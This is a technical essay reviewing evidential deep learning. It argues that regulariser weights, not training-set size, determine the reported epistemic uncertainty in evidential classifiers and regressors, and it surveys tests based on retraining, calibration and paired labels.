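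The last two columns show a separate problem. Noise in the outcome is a property of the world, so it should not depend on λ, yet the reported probability of a class that is certain ranges from 0.999 to 0.18 depending on λ. The prior value of 1 on each of the other nine classes causes this. Measuring accuracy does not reveal the problem, because 1 + tₖ/λ ranks the classes in the same order for every λ.

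Vacuity depends on λ only through the product Kλ, so a weight is hard to interpret without the number of classes. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, sets the weight to 1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and to 0.01 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The product is 10 in both cases, so the formula would give both a vacuity of 0.91. However, those networks train on squared error, so the formula does not predict their output.

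### One target behind several methods

Shen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 extends the result to methods that look quite different. It turns each label into a target Dirichlet by adding 1/λ to the flat Dirichlet's parameter for the observed class. With three classes and λ = 0.01, the label "truck" becomes (101, 1, 1). Training then consists of bringing the network's Dirichlet close to these targets, averaged over the training examples.

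In prior networks, the designers openly choose the amount to add, 100 or 1,000, and keep a separate term for out-of-distribution examples. Belief matching, which Joo, Chung and Seo proposed in 2020, derives the same loss as above, the log loss plus a KL penalty, from Bayesian inference. Posterior networks use a loss that rewards the entropy of the Dirichlet, which is equivalent to the same penalty with a flat prior. This loss still pulls the total towards K + 1/λ, even though posterior networks also multiply an estimated density by the size of the training set, which resembles counting.

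With squared error and a penalty that covers all the evidence, the target is a bell curve centered on the true class probabilities. Its variance is λ/2 in each direction, and it is cut off where probabilities would leave the range from 0 to 1. No Dirichlet has quite that shape, so there is no formula for the parameters. This target doesn't depend on the sample size either.

Theorem 4.1 includes the forward KL divergence, which the first prior networks used, but Theorem 5.1 does not. The two directions of the divergence combine conflicting labels differently. Suppose 70% of the pictures that look a certain way show trucks and 30% show cars, again with λ = 0.01. The reverse divergence averages the logarithms of the two target densities, (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1), which gives the single Dirichlet (71, 31, 1). The forward divergence averages the densities themselves, so its target has one peak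 at "certainly a truck" and another at "certainly a car". Shen and colleagues point out that a Dirichlet with a single peak has to spread out to cover both, which can hurt accuracy.

Some methods fall outside both theorems. Distillation does because its target comes from other networks. A 2023 variant reweights errors by the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply a distribution responds to its parameters. It falls outside because the term that the derivation discards as a constant depends on the network's output. Shen and colleagues say that this variant would still fit an arbitrary target, but they do not derive one. The 2018 loss as published also falls outside because it exempts the true class's evidence from the penalty.

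### What happened as the training set grew

Shen and colleagues then tested both predictions on trained networks. To test the first, they trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes and measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out data. Accuracy rose with sample size, while mutual information stayed almost constant. To test the second, they varied λ, and the aleatoric estimate changed with it.

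Their real images come from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. They used 80% of each original training set for training and the rest for validation, trained two standard image networks (VGG16 and ResNet18), and averaged results over five runs. They found the same two patterns on artificial data consisting of three clusters of points in a plane with a variance of 0.25.

Their default λ was 0.0001. At that setting, the ideal mutual information for ten classes is about 0.0004 nats and the ideal vacuity is 0.001, so the uncertainty that stays constant should be very small. Shen and colleagues stress that the uncertainty never vanishes with more data. For small λ, I would instead emphasize that the target vacuity is already 0.001 when the network has seen only a few hundred images.

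 The more damaging failure at this setting is therefore confidence on too little data, not doubt that survives a great deal of it.

Shen and colleagues trained a single Dirichlet network to imitate a hundred ordinary networks, each trained on a different random subset of the data. The Dirichlet network's mutual information fell steadily as the training set grew. This counts against the idea that a flat curve appears because mutual information barely responds to sample size in any network of this kind.

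### A model in which examples share nothing

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, reach the same target from Bayesian statistics by asking which statistical model would make evidential training correct inference. Their approach explains why the evidence does not accumulate.

In the model they find, each training example has its own list of class probabilities, drawn independently from the flat Dirichlet. Each list produces one label, which the update counts 1/λ times. Bayes' rule then adds 1/λ to the Dirichlet parameter for that example's observed class. A new example keeps the flat prior, because the labels of other examples carry no information about its list.

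Such a model cannot predict anything without the network. Variational inference approximates an exact Bayesian posterior with the member of a simpler family that is closest in KL divergence. It is "amortised" when one function computes the approximation for every example from its input, instead of each example being fitted separately. Carlotti and colleagues state in Theorem 2.9 that fitting a network to all the single-example posteriors in this way is the same optimisation as evidential training with the log loss and a penalty on all the evidence.

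Similar pictures influence each other because one network fits them all, but the network averages their labels instead of counting them. If ten indistinguishable pictures are all labelled "truck", with three classes and λ = 1, a Bayesian who believed that they shared one list of class probabilities would end up with (11, 1, 1). Evidential training gives each picture a separate target of (2, 1, 1), so the best single output for all ten is also (2, 1, 1). Carlotti and colleagues also write down the model with shared probabilities, in which counts do accumulate, but it pools only examples with exactly equal inputs, which practically never occur when inputs are continuous, as with photographs.

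They add a result for networks that fit their training labels perfectly. If a network is flexible enough and training reaches the lowest possible loss, its evidence on each training example is 1/λ for the observed label and zero for every other class, so the vacuity is again K/(K + 1/λ). Suppose the 70/30 pictures of trucks and cars are all slightly different and the network memorises them. With ten classes and λ = 0.01, it then gives each picture's own label a probability of 0.92, and the 70/30 split disappears from its output. The vacuity is 0.09, the same as if the network had learned the split correctly.

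To test this, Carlotti and colleagues drew 100,000 points from two round clusters about ten standard deviations apart and trained a small network at six settings. The average vacuity on the training points followed the formula closely.

| 1/λ | Predicted vacuity | Measured vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.286 | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
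| 500 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

This is good evidence that ordinary training can reach the predicted optimum, at least on an easy problem. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sample size, which was 100,000 throughout. The clusters hardly overlap, so the experiment also cannot distinguish a network that memorised its labels from one that learned the class probabilities.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, give much the same derivation but view EDL more favourably, as a legitimate generalised form of Bayesian inference in which 1/λ sets how much each observation counts. They show that mutual information is roughly (K − 1)/(2S) when the parameter sum S is large, so it carries nearly the same information as vacuity. They accept that this uncertainty does not shrink to zero with more data, and they follow Malinin and Gales in calling it distributional, since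 EDL keeps only a single best estimate of the network's weights.

The mathematics is not in dispute, but a posterior can be correct for a model that nobody believes. This model treats ten pictures of the same truck as unrelated, which few people would accept. Liu and colleagues also say that the network learns the strength of the evidence separately for each input. The architecture allows this, but at the optimum of the log-loss objective they derive, the strength is 1/λ for every input. Any variation across familiar inputs is therefore a departure from that optimum.

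### Limited networks and unfinished training

Theorem 5.1 assumes a network that can represent any function. Real networks cannot, but some limitations don't change the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. For example, if a model must use one Dirichlet for a whole region of inputs, as a decision tree does, the best choice uses the region's average class probabilities, and the parameters still sum to K + 1/λ.

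Other limitations do let the total evidence vary. Suppose a network computes evidence as the exponential of a score, and its scores change linearly between a clear truck and a clear car. With λ = 0.01, the truck score might fall from 4.6 to −4.6 while the car score rises by the same amount. The total evidence is about 100 at either end but only 2 in the middle, where both scores are zero. With three classes, the vacuity rises from 0.03 to 0.60 and then falls back. This rise comes from the shape of the exponential, although a user could easily mistake it for a sensible sign of ignorance near the boundary. More pictures of half-hidden vehicles would not remove it unless the network were flexible enough to change its scores nonlinearly.

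The theorem also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) describes one way training can fall short. A network can map training examples into regions of zero evidence, where it stops learning from them, and penalties on incorrect evidence tend to push examples towards those regions. The vacuity of these examples stays near 1. In a sense this reflects a real lack of learning, but the cause is stalled optimisation, which can happen even when data is plentiful.

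The training schedule also affects the reported uncertainty, because many implementations raise λ gradually. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) describes a schedule that reaches the full weight only in the last epoch, since the penalty can otherwise dominate early training. If the penalty covers all the evidence, the target vacuity rises with λ. For ten classes and the log loss, it is 0.50 at λ = 0.1, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 1. If training stops before λ reaches its full weight, the network has been trained toward a lower vacuity than the full weight would give.

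So real networks do depart from the constant, but none of these departures comes from a count of relevant examples, which is what a user would need them to reflect.

### What survives under the 2018 loss

The remaining premise is that the penalty covers all the evidence. Carlotti and colleagues, like Shen and colleagues, attribute such a penalty to Sensoy and colleagues, whose penalty actually exempts some of the evidence. Neither paper works out what this exemption changes, but a case with two classes is enough to show it.

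Suppose half of the pictures that look a certain way show trucks and half show cars. By symmetry the best output is (a, a) for some a. Whichever label a picture has, the loss exempts one of the two parameters and penalises the other. The expected loss is

0.5 + 0.5/(2a + 1) + λ × (ln a − 1 + 1/a)

The second term is the variance, which falls as a grows, and the third is the penalty, which rises. They balance at a = 1.12 when λ is 1, the value Sensoy and colleagues used from the tenth epoch on. The vacuity is then 0.89. The same calculation for other mixtures and weights gives the vacuity that minimizes the 2018 loss with unlimited data.

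| Share of trucks | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Part of the critique does not apply to this loss. Vacuity now varies among familiar inputs, and an input whose class is certain no longer gets an inflated aleatoric estimate. The values in the bottom row do not depend on λ, because the evidence for trucks is not penalized and can grow without limit.

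Vacuity still does not depend on the sample size, however, and λ still determines it wherever labels vary. A new problem is that vacuity in the right-hand column rises with the noise in the labels. Unlimited data establish that the chance of a truck is exactly one half, yet the loss favours a vacuity of 0.89, which a user would read as almost no evidence. Bengs and colleagues had warned that a penalised loss can favour a nearly flat distribution for a fair coin, and the exemption does not prevent this. At λ = 0.01 the order of the first two rows reverses, so vacuity is not a dependable measure of noise either.

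Perfect memorisation also has a different result under this loss. If a network can treat each training picture as a separate case, every picture belongs in the bottom row, and the loss rewards zero vacuity on all of them, including the ambiguous ones.

*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the averaged loss and the ordinary loss at the Dirichlet's mean shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(S + 1). The data term therefore hardly depends on the amount of evidence once evidence is high. For ten classes with a certain label, raising the evidence from 100 to 1,000 lowers the 2018 loss by less than 0.01. Because the loss changes so little, the point at which evidence stops growing in practice depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and similar choices. A larger dataset may well produce more evidence simply because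 each epoch contains more steps.

The penalty can still indirectly affect evidence for the true class, which it exempts. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) measured evidence with and without the 2018 penalty. With the penalty, total evidence for the wrong classes fell to nearly zero, and evidence for the true class also fell. The paper's explanation is that the loss mainly fits probabilities, so a network with little evidence for the wrong classes needs less evidence for the true class.

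### Inputs unlike the training data

All these results concern inputs that the training distribution can produce. The loss is an average over such inputs, so two networks that agree on all of them have the same loss, even if one outputs a vacuity of 0.01 on an unfamiliar object and the other outputs 0.99. Theorem 5.1 therefore does not establish whether uncertainty will be high on unfamiliar inputs.

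Defenders of EDL expect evidential training to lead to high vacuity on unseen samples, a view stated in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025). A plausible mechanism is that the network produces evidence only when it detects features it has learned, so an object without those features leaves the parameters near their prior value of 1. But an unseen object may share many features with a known class, and the loss does not train the network to withhold evidence in that case.

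The extra term in prior networks controls uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, but only for the kinds of example that an engineer has supplied. Shen and colleagues mapped uncertainty across the plane in their three-cluster data and found that belief matching, which has no such term, could not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them. Smaller values of the weight λ still made evidential networks better at detecting unfamiliar images, but this was observed in trained networks and does not follow from the theorem.

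## What faithful epistemic uncertainty would have to match

An evidential network's uncertainty can be wrong only if there is a correct value to compare it with. Aleatoric uncertainty has such a value, at least in principle. If 70% of the vehicles that look a certain way are trucks, that proportion is the same whatever the network has learned. Epistemic uncertainty depends on what the network has learned, so two networks trained on different pictures should report different amounts of it for the same input, and both can be right. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) compares the debate over which uncertainty can be reduced with the old disagreement between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians, since the answer depends on what one counts as knowledge. Critics have judged evidential networks by a frequentist standard.

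### Retraining as a standard

A training set is a random sample, and a different sample of the same size would have produced a different network. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, turn this into a definition. To get the reference distribution for an input x:

1. Draw a fresh training set of N examples from the source of the original data.
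2. Train an ordinary network on it with an ordinary first-order loss.
3. Record the class probabilities that this network gives for x.

Repeating these steps many times gives a spread of predictions. If the spread is wide, the prediction for x depends heavily on which training sample was drawn. An evidential network is trained on only one training set, but ideally its second-order distribution would be close to this spread.

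For a coin, the ordinary learner's prediction is the observed share of heads. If the true chance of heads is 0.7, this share has a standard deviation of 0.145 across samples of ten tosses, close to the 0.13 of a Bayesian who has seen seven heads in ten. With 1,000 tosses, the standard deviation falls to 0.0145. The reference distribution shrinks towards a point as data accumulate, as Bengs and colleagues had asked of a second-order learner.

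### What the losses produce instead

Jürgens and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that, without a regulariser, a sufficiently flexible evidential network can reach the lowest possible training loss by outputting a Dirac distribution for every training input. The theorem uses Jensen's inequality in the same way as the 2022 theorem by Bengs and colleagues, and extends that result from a single coin to networks whose output varies with the input, and to numerical predictions and counts.

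Theorem 3.4 adds the usual regulariser, the KL divergence from a fixed distribution, summed over the training examples. The proof rewrites this penalty as a constraint, since a network that minimises the data term plus λ times the penalty also minimises the data term alone among all networks whose penalty is no larger than its own. With a flat prior, limiting the total penalty limits how far the outputs can depart from flatness, so choosing λ sets the total uncertainty for the training set. Jürgens and colleagues call this an uncertainty budget "that cannot be exceeded", though strictly the constraint sets a minimum for total uncertainty. Minimising the averaged loss lowers uncertainty to this minimum, so the network ends up with exactly the budgeted amount. If λ is small enough, that amount is less than the reference distribution requires.

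The theorem is weak. It states that for any data source there are some λ and some input for which the evidential output differs from the reference distribution. One bad λ is enough to make it true, and λ = 0 is allowed, so the theorem does not rule out a match for a well-chosen λ.

Shen and colleagues' formula for the ideal output gives the Dirichlet for a fair coin a variance of 0.25/(3 + 1/λ) under the log loss with two classes. The reference distribution has a variance of 0.25/N, where N is the number of tosses. At λ = 0.01, the two are equal only when N is 103, and with 1,000 tosses the evidential variance is almost ten times too large. Someone who knew N could reset λ to match for a single coin, but a classifier has one λ for all its inputs, and the reference distribution is wider for some inputs than for others.

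### A test on simulated data

The reference distribution requires unlimited fresh data, so Jürgens and colleagues tested evidential networks on a problem they had constructed. Each input x is a single number, and the label is 1 with probability

0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx)

They drew training inputs evenly between 0 and 0.5, where this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back. They then examined predictions from 0 to 1, so half the range had no training data. The labels are so noisy that learning the curve precisely takes many examples, even though the problem looks easy.

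All the networks had two hidden layers and 32 neurons, and were trained for 5,000 epochs. The ordinary networks had one output, for the probability, and the evidential networks had two, for the parameters of a two-class Dirichlet. At each sample size (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), the researchers retrained the ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets to estimate the reference distribution. They then compared that distribution's 95% band with the band from an evidential network trained on one dataset.

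Without a regulariser, the evidential band nearly vanished, as Theorem 3.3 predicts. With λ = 0.01 it widened, but at all three sample sizes it still differed substantially from the reference band, especially between 0.5 and 1, where there were no data. Shen and colleagues' formula suggests a mismatch within the training range too, because at λ = 0.01 the ideal network has a standard deviation of about 0.05 where the true probability is 0.5 and 0.03 where it is 0.9, whether it has seen 100 examples or 1,000. For inputs above 0.5, the loss does not constrain the band, so its width is whatever the fitted function happens to produce.

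Jürgens and colleagues also varied λ over 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 and measured the Wasserstein distance between the evidential and reference distributions at 100 points. This is the average distance probability mass would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was relatively high both with and without training data nearby, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made no clear difference.

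That last result is less damaging than it sounds, because the Wasserstein distance is a poor test of width. The reference distribution is centred on the average prediction over many datasets, but an evidential network is trained on only one, so its mean will usually be off centre. Suppose the reference is a bell curve and the evidential mean is one standard deviation from its centre. The distance is then 1.00 standard deviations if the evidential distribution has exactly the right width, and 1.17 if it is a Dirac distribution. A network with exactly the right epistemic uncertainty could therefore score only slightly better than one with none. The comparison of bands is better evidence, although it comes from a toy problem and shows one evidential fit per setting.

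In a second experiment, the researchers trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 epochs, changing only the random starting weights. No Dirichlet minimises the unregularised loss, so training without a regulariser should never settle. The average parameters were indeed still growing at the end, so the reported uncertainty depended on when training stopped. The regulariser greatly slowed this growth. The researchers also tested a loss that scores only the mean of the second-order distribution. Because many distributions share a mean, the parameters varied widely between runs until the researchers added a regulariser.

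### Objections to the standard

The reference distribution depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. Jürgens and colleagues regard it as what one might expect from an evidential network that shares those choices with the ordinary one, not as the true epistemic uncertainty. The dependence matters most away from the data. If a rigid model such as logistic regression is retrained on ever larger samples of inputs between 0 and 0.5, the retrained versions come to agree about x = 0.75 as well. The reference distribution there shrinks to a point, even though the samples contain nothing near 0.75 and the shared prediction may be badly wrong.

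A more basic Bayesian objection is that uncertainty should depend on the tosses actually seen, while the reference distribution describes tosses that might have been seen instead. If a coin always lands heads, every sample gives a share of 100%, so the reference distribution is a Dirac distribution after just one toss. A Bayesian who started from the flat Dirichlet would then hold parameters (2, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.24, and most people would agree with her. Retrained image classifiers do differ even when every label is certain, because each has generalised from different pictures. But the coin shows that models can agree under retraining even when the data leave the answer uncertain.

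Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose a Bayesian standard in which uncertainty is the loss a learner expects when it makes the best decision its beliefs allow. This expected loss is the variance of the learner's beliefs when it predicts a single number under squared error, and their entropy when it predicts probabilities under log loss. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which further data would lower it. An evidential network's Dirichlet would have to support forecasts of this reduction, which is difficult if its width does not depend on the amount of data.

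They also dispute splitting total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts that add up, with mutual information as the epistemic part. They argue that on a finite dataset, the aleatoric term only estimates the uncertainty that more data would leave, and the epistemic term the uncertainty it would remove, and that both estimates can be very inaccurate. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats a separate complaint from earlier work, that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. It is 0.19 nats for an untossed coin with a flat distribution over its bias, but 0.69 for a coin known to have either two heads or two tails. The paper favors splitting the variance of each class instead, but the epistemic part of the variance orders these two coins the same way, at 0.08 and 0.25.

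Ensembles do not match the reference distribution either. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, extend it to include the randomness of training itself, such as the starting weights. The variance of the retrained predictions then has two parts:

Total variance = average over datasets of (variance over random starts) + variance over datasets of (average over random starts)

A deep ensemble trains all its members on one dataset, so their disagreement estimates only the first part. On a simulated regression problem, the researchers trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 datasets, and compared their spread with that of a ten-member ensemble. The ensemble underestimated the spread of the 200 networks, as did the other second-order methods they tried, including ensembles whose members each train on a random resample of the data.

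Their problem also had a region where the true curve was hard to learn and the noise was close to zero. The ensemble members all made similar errors there, so the epistemic estimate was low and the ensemble's error was counted as noise in the data. The reference distribution also misses this shared error, because it measures how much retrained networks differ from each other, not how far they all are from the truth. Jiménez and colleagues advise users to treat any epistemic estimate as a lower bound.

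The mismatch with the reference distribution shows that the spread of evidential networks does not estimate sampling variation, and no one has proposed another quantity that it does estimate. The mismatch does not show that these networks are worse than the alternatives.

### Ranking inputs and measuring ignorance

Users can interpret an uncertainty score as relative or absolute. A relative score ranks inputs by the network's epistemic uncertainty, while an absolute score measures how far the predicted probability is likely to be from the true one. A reviewer who has time to check twenty pictures a day needs only the ranking, and can take the twenty with the highest scores. But if the reviewer has to decide for each picture whether the uncertainty justifies a second look, the score must be meaningful in absolute terms.

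Jürgens and colleagues note that out-of-distribution detection and active learning, in which a model selects the examples to have labelled, use only the ranking of uncertainty scores. They think this probably explains why evidential networks do well on such tasks. AUROC, the usual measure of detection, depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every vacuity would leave it unchanged. They also suggest that evidential scores may work as estimates of how densely the training data cover a region, but say this needs more research.

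Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, give an example of a score that ranks well and misleads in size. In their simulation, a clinic has borderline patients whose predicted probability is about 0.5. In one group each patient's true probability really is about 0.5. In the other, a hidden subtype makes it either 0.12 or 0.88, and the predictor cannot tell which. Referring a patient to a specialist panel costs 0.06 and is worthwhile only for the second group. For a patient with a mean prediction of 0.5, the expected gain is

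2 × epistemic variance − 0.06

The true variance in the second group is 0.144, so a referral gains about 0.23. In the first group, a referral loses 0.06. The raw variance estimates ranked the groups correctly, and when the clinic referred every patient with a positive estimated gain, it did as well as it would have with perfect information. But the estimates for the second group were too low. Once the clinic required an estimated gain of roughly 0.06, it stopped referring that group, although the real gain was almost four times the requirement. An AUROC computed from the same scores would not have revealed the problem.

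### A test that cancels the spread

Testing the absolute reading by retraining on fresh datasets is impossible for most real problems. Hoarau proposed a test in June 2026, called epistemic calibration, that needs only held-out labels. It requires the share of positive labels to match the mean of each second-order distribution, but passing it does not show that a predictor's spread is right.

The score that goes with the test makes this plainer. For each group of inputs with the same output, it compares two quantities. One is the reported variance. The other is the average squared difference between the observed share of positive labels and a probability drawn from the predictor's distribution. Hoarau proves that the two are equal exactly when the predictor passes. But the second quantity always equals

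variance + (observed share − mean)²

Subtracting the variance leaves only the squared gap between the share and the mean. If 70% of a group are trucks and the predictor's mean is 0.6, the score is 0.01 whether the reported standard deviation is 0 or 0.3. Apart from errors from grouping similar outputs into bins, the score measures first-order probabilities.

On two overlapping clusters of points, Bayesian logistic regression passed the test almost perfectly, and random forests did worst among the methods the test was designed for. On CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks of recognising one class against the rest, Monte Carlo dropout and a close relative called DropConnect did well. Among the methods the test was designed for, random forests again did worst and Bayesian logistic regression, whose straight decision boundaries do not suit the images, did second worst. These differences are better evidence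 about which predictors have accurate probabilities than about which epistemic estimates to trust, though Hoarau uses them for the latter. None of the tested models was an evidential network.

### Two labels for the same input

Testing the spread requires more information than one label per input. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains why with an example in which a predictor gives each X-ray in a large set a 50% chance of showing a need for a cast. Every scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the predictor unable to tell them apart. With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the answers are yes in either case. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree on about half the scans if all are ambiguous, and on none if all are clear.

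The arithmetic is short. If a scan's true probability is p, the chance of two yes labels is p². Averaging over the set and subtracting the square of the mean probability gives the variance of p across the set:

Variance of p = share of yes-yes pairs − (share of yes)²

For the ambiguous scans this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the others it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A predictor is second-order calibrated if its mean and variance match those of the true probabilities among the inputs it does not distinguish. Anyone with paired labels can check epistemic uncertainty defined this way. The second label also removes the obstacle to a strictly proper loss for second-order predictions, because the expected loss can then depend on both the mean and the variance of a learner's belief.

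Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train networks on such pairs to predict both labels jointly under the ordinary log loss. They then measure how much being given one label changes the network's prediction of the other. If the network already predicts the true probabilities, the extra label does not change its prediction. If a first "yes" raises the probability of a second from 0.5 to 1, the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The researchers prove that a network is second-order calibrated if and only if its predictions of pairs are calibrated. Calibration also guarantees that, among inputs to which the network assigns a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction.

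The test used CIFAR-10H, which has more than 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, enough to estimate the true label probabilities well. A harder version added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The other methods received the same two labels per image as separate examples. In the table, a faithful method's reported variance would equal its actual squared error, both summed over the classes.

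| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Same, with a Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The evidential network's error was about eight times its own estimate. Much of that error came from poor class probabilities, and the network was also less accurate than the ensemble (88.5% against 94.9%), so the table does not isolate the quality of its spread. Still, the spread gave little indication of the error. The ensemble predicted better, but its reported variance was the same on both versions even though its error nearly tripled. In a separate one-dimensional example, the evidential network was underconfident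 in a region it had fitted well. One would expect errors in both directions if λ and the details of training determined the reported uncertainty.

Paired labels can also correct a network after training. Ciosek and colleagues learn a map from a predictor's reported mean and variance to calibrated ones, after adding a little noise to the scores so that the map is smooth enough to estimate. In one simulation with 20 deliberately undertrained networks, a correction based on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation between their variance and the true variance from 0.10 to 0.74. They say the method also applies to evidential outputs, but it can use only distinctions that the outputs already make. In the ideal evidential network under the log loss, the mean determines the variance, so the correction could assign each mean its average epistemic variance but could not separate two inputs with the same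 mean.

### When sensor images have a second label

Ahdritz and colleagues name two sources of repeated labels: several experts who each label the same example, and a teacher model that a student network can query many times. They exclude outcomes that happen once, such as a patient's recovery.

Whether a sensor image can get a second independent label depends on what the label records. If it records an analyst's judgement of the image, a second analyst can label the image without seeing the first label. The network then learns where it fails to predict analysts' judgements. If the same decoy fools both analysts, they will agree, and their agreement will count as evidence that the image is clear.

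If the label records what the vehicle was, as verified on the ground, no second label exists. Entering the same label twice would make every pair agree, so the method would classify all uncertainty as epistemic, even for an image too blurred to identify the vehicle. Another photograph of the vehicle does not help either, because it is a new input with its own label probabilities. A teacher model can supply unlimited labels, but this is distillation, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

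Even genuine pairs guarantee calibration only on average over inputs from the same source as the paired examples, so the guarantee does not cover a kind of vehicle absent from that source.

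## Why evidential regression cannot separate noise from ignorance

A network that predicts a number, such as the distance to a vehicle, has the same shortage of labels as a classifier, because each training photograph comes with only one measured distance. If the network's estimate differs from that measurement by two metres, the cause could be noise in the measurement or ignorance in the network. Deep evidential regression is meant to report the two separately in a single forward pass, but its equations show exactly which part of the output the measurements do not determine.

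### Four outputs for one distance

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, assume that measured values scatter around a mean μ in a bell curve with variance σ². Their network outputs a distribution over possible pairs (μ, σ²), called the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. It has four parameters:

- γ is the best estimate of the mean and serves as the prediction.
- ν is the number of imaginary observations behind that estimate.
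- α sets how firmly the distribution commits to a value of the variance.
- β sets the scale of the variance.

To draw a pair, first draw σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers with parameters α and β. Then draw μ from a normal distribution with mean γ and variance σ²/ν. The two kinds of uncertainty are

Aleatoric variance = average of σ² = β/(α − 1)

Epistemic variance = variance of μ = β/(ν(α − 1))

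The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the average of ν measurements has 1/ν the variance of a single measurement. Bayesian updating on n measurements of the same distance would add n to ν and n/2 to α. As n grows, the epistemic variance would shrink towards zero and the aleatoric variance would settle at the true noise level. The network instead learns ν by minimising its loss, without counting measurements.

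### Four outputs, three constraints

The training data contain measured distances but not values of μ and σ². The data term is therefore the log loss of the measured distance under a distribution averaged over all pairs (μ, σ²). This average is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. Its centre is γ, its tails depend on α, and its squared width is β(1 + ν)/(να).

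This distribution depends only on γ, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. Since the network has four outputs, it can change ν freely as long as β changes to keep the combination constant. Suppose α = 2 and β(1 + ν)/ν = 2, with distances in metres.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 2 |

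All three rows describe the same Student-t distribution, so they have the same data loss on any dataset, however large. But the share of variance attributed to ignorance is 91% in the first row and 9% in the last. An engineer would collect more training photographs if they believed the first figure, but buy a better rangefinder if they believed the second.

As with class labels, a second independent measurement of the same scene would help separate noise from ignorance. In this model the correlation between the two measurements is 1/(1 + ν), or 0.91, 0.5 and 0.09 for the three rows, but it can't be observed with only one measurement per photograph. Similar photographs could serve as rough repeats if the true distance changes smoothly between them, but the data term scores each photograph separately and so doesn't use their similarity.

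### How the penalty breaks the tie

Something other than the data term has to choose ν. In classification, the regulariser measures the KL divergence from a flat Dirichlet. Amini and colleagues could not copy this, because the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. They penalise evidence in proportion to the error instead:

Penalty = λ × |y − γ| × (2ν + α)

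The bracketed term is their measure of total evidence. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, point out that ν + 2α would match the number of imaginary observations better, since ν of them support the mean and 2α support the variance.

With an error of one metre, the three rows of the table incur penalties of 2.2λ, 4λ and 22λ. Their data terms are equal, so the first row has the lowest loss. As long as the measurements contain any noise, the average error stays above zero, and the loss keeps falling as ν and β shrink together. In the limit, the aleatoric variance is 0 and the epistemic variance is 2. Taking more measurements with the noisy rangefinder would not change this. Meinert and colleagues conclude that a loss that can be lowered in this way, whatever the data, is uninformative about the four parameters. The review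 *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise warns that the learned epistemic uncertainty may not vanish with infinite data.

Other ways of breaking the tie give different splits between noise and ignorance. Jürgens and colleagues used a regulariser in their regression experiments that rewards the entropy of the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Their entropy formula implies that the best ν for any given fit is exactly 2, for every input and every positive λ, although they do not derive this. A particle-physics study, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), also tried forcing ν to equal 2α. For the same fit as before, these rules give the following splits.

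| Rule for choosing ν | ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty scaled by the error | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 2 |
| Reward for entropy | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| ν fixed at 2α | 4 | 1.60 | 0.40 |

The last rule lets the data influence ν through α, but α describes how heavy the tails of the errors are, not how many relevant examples the network was trained on.

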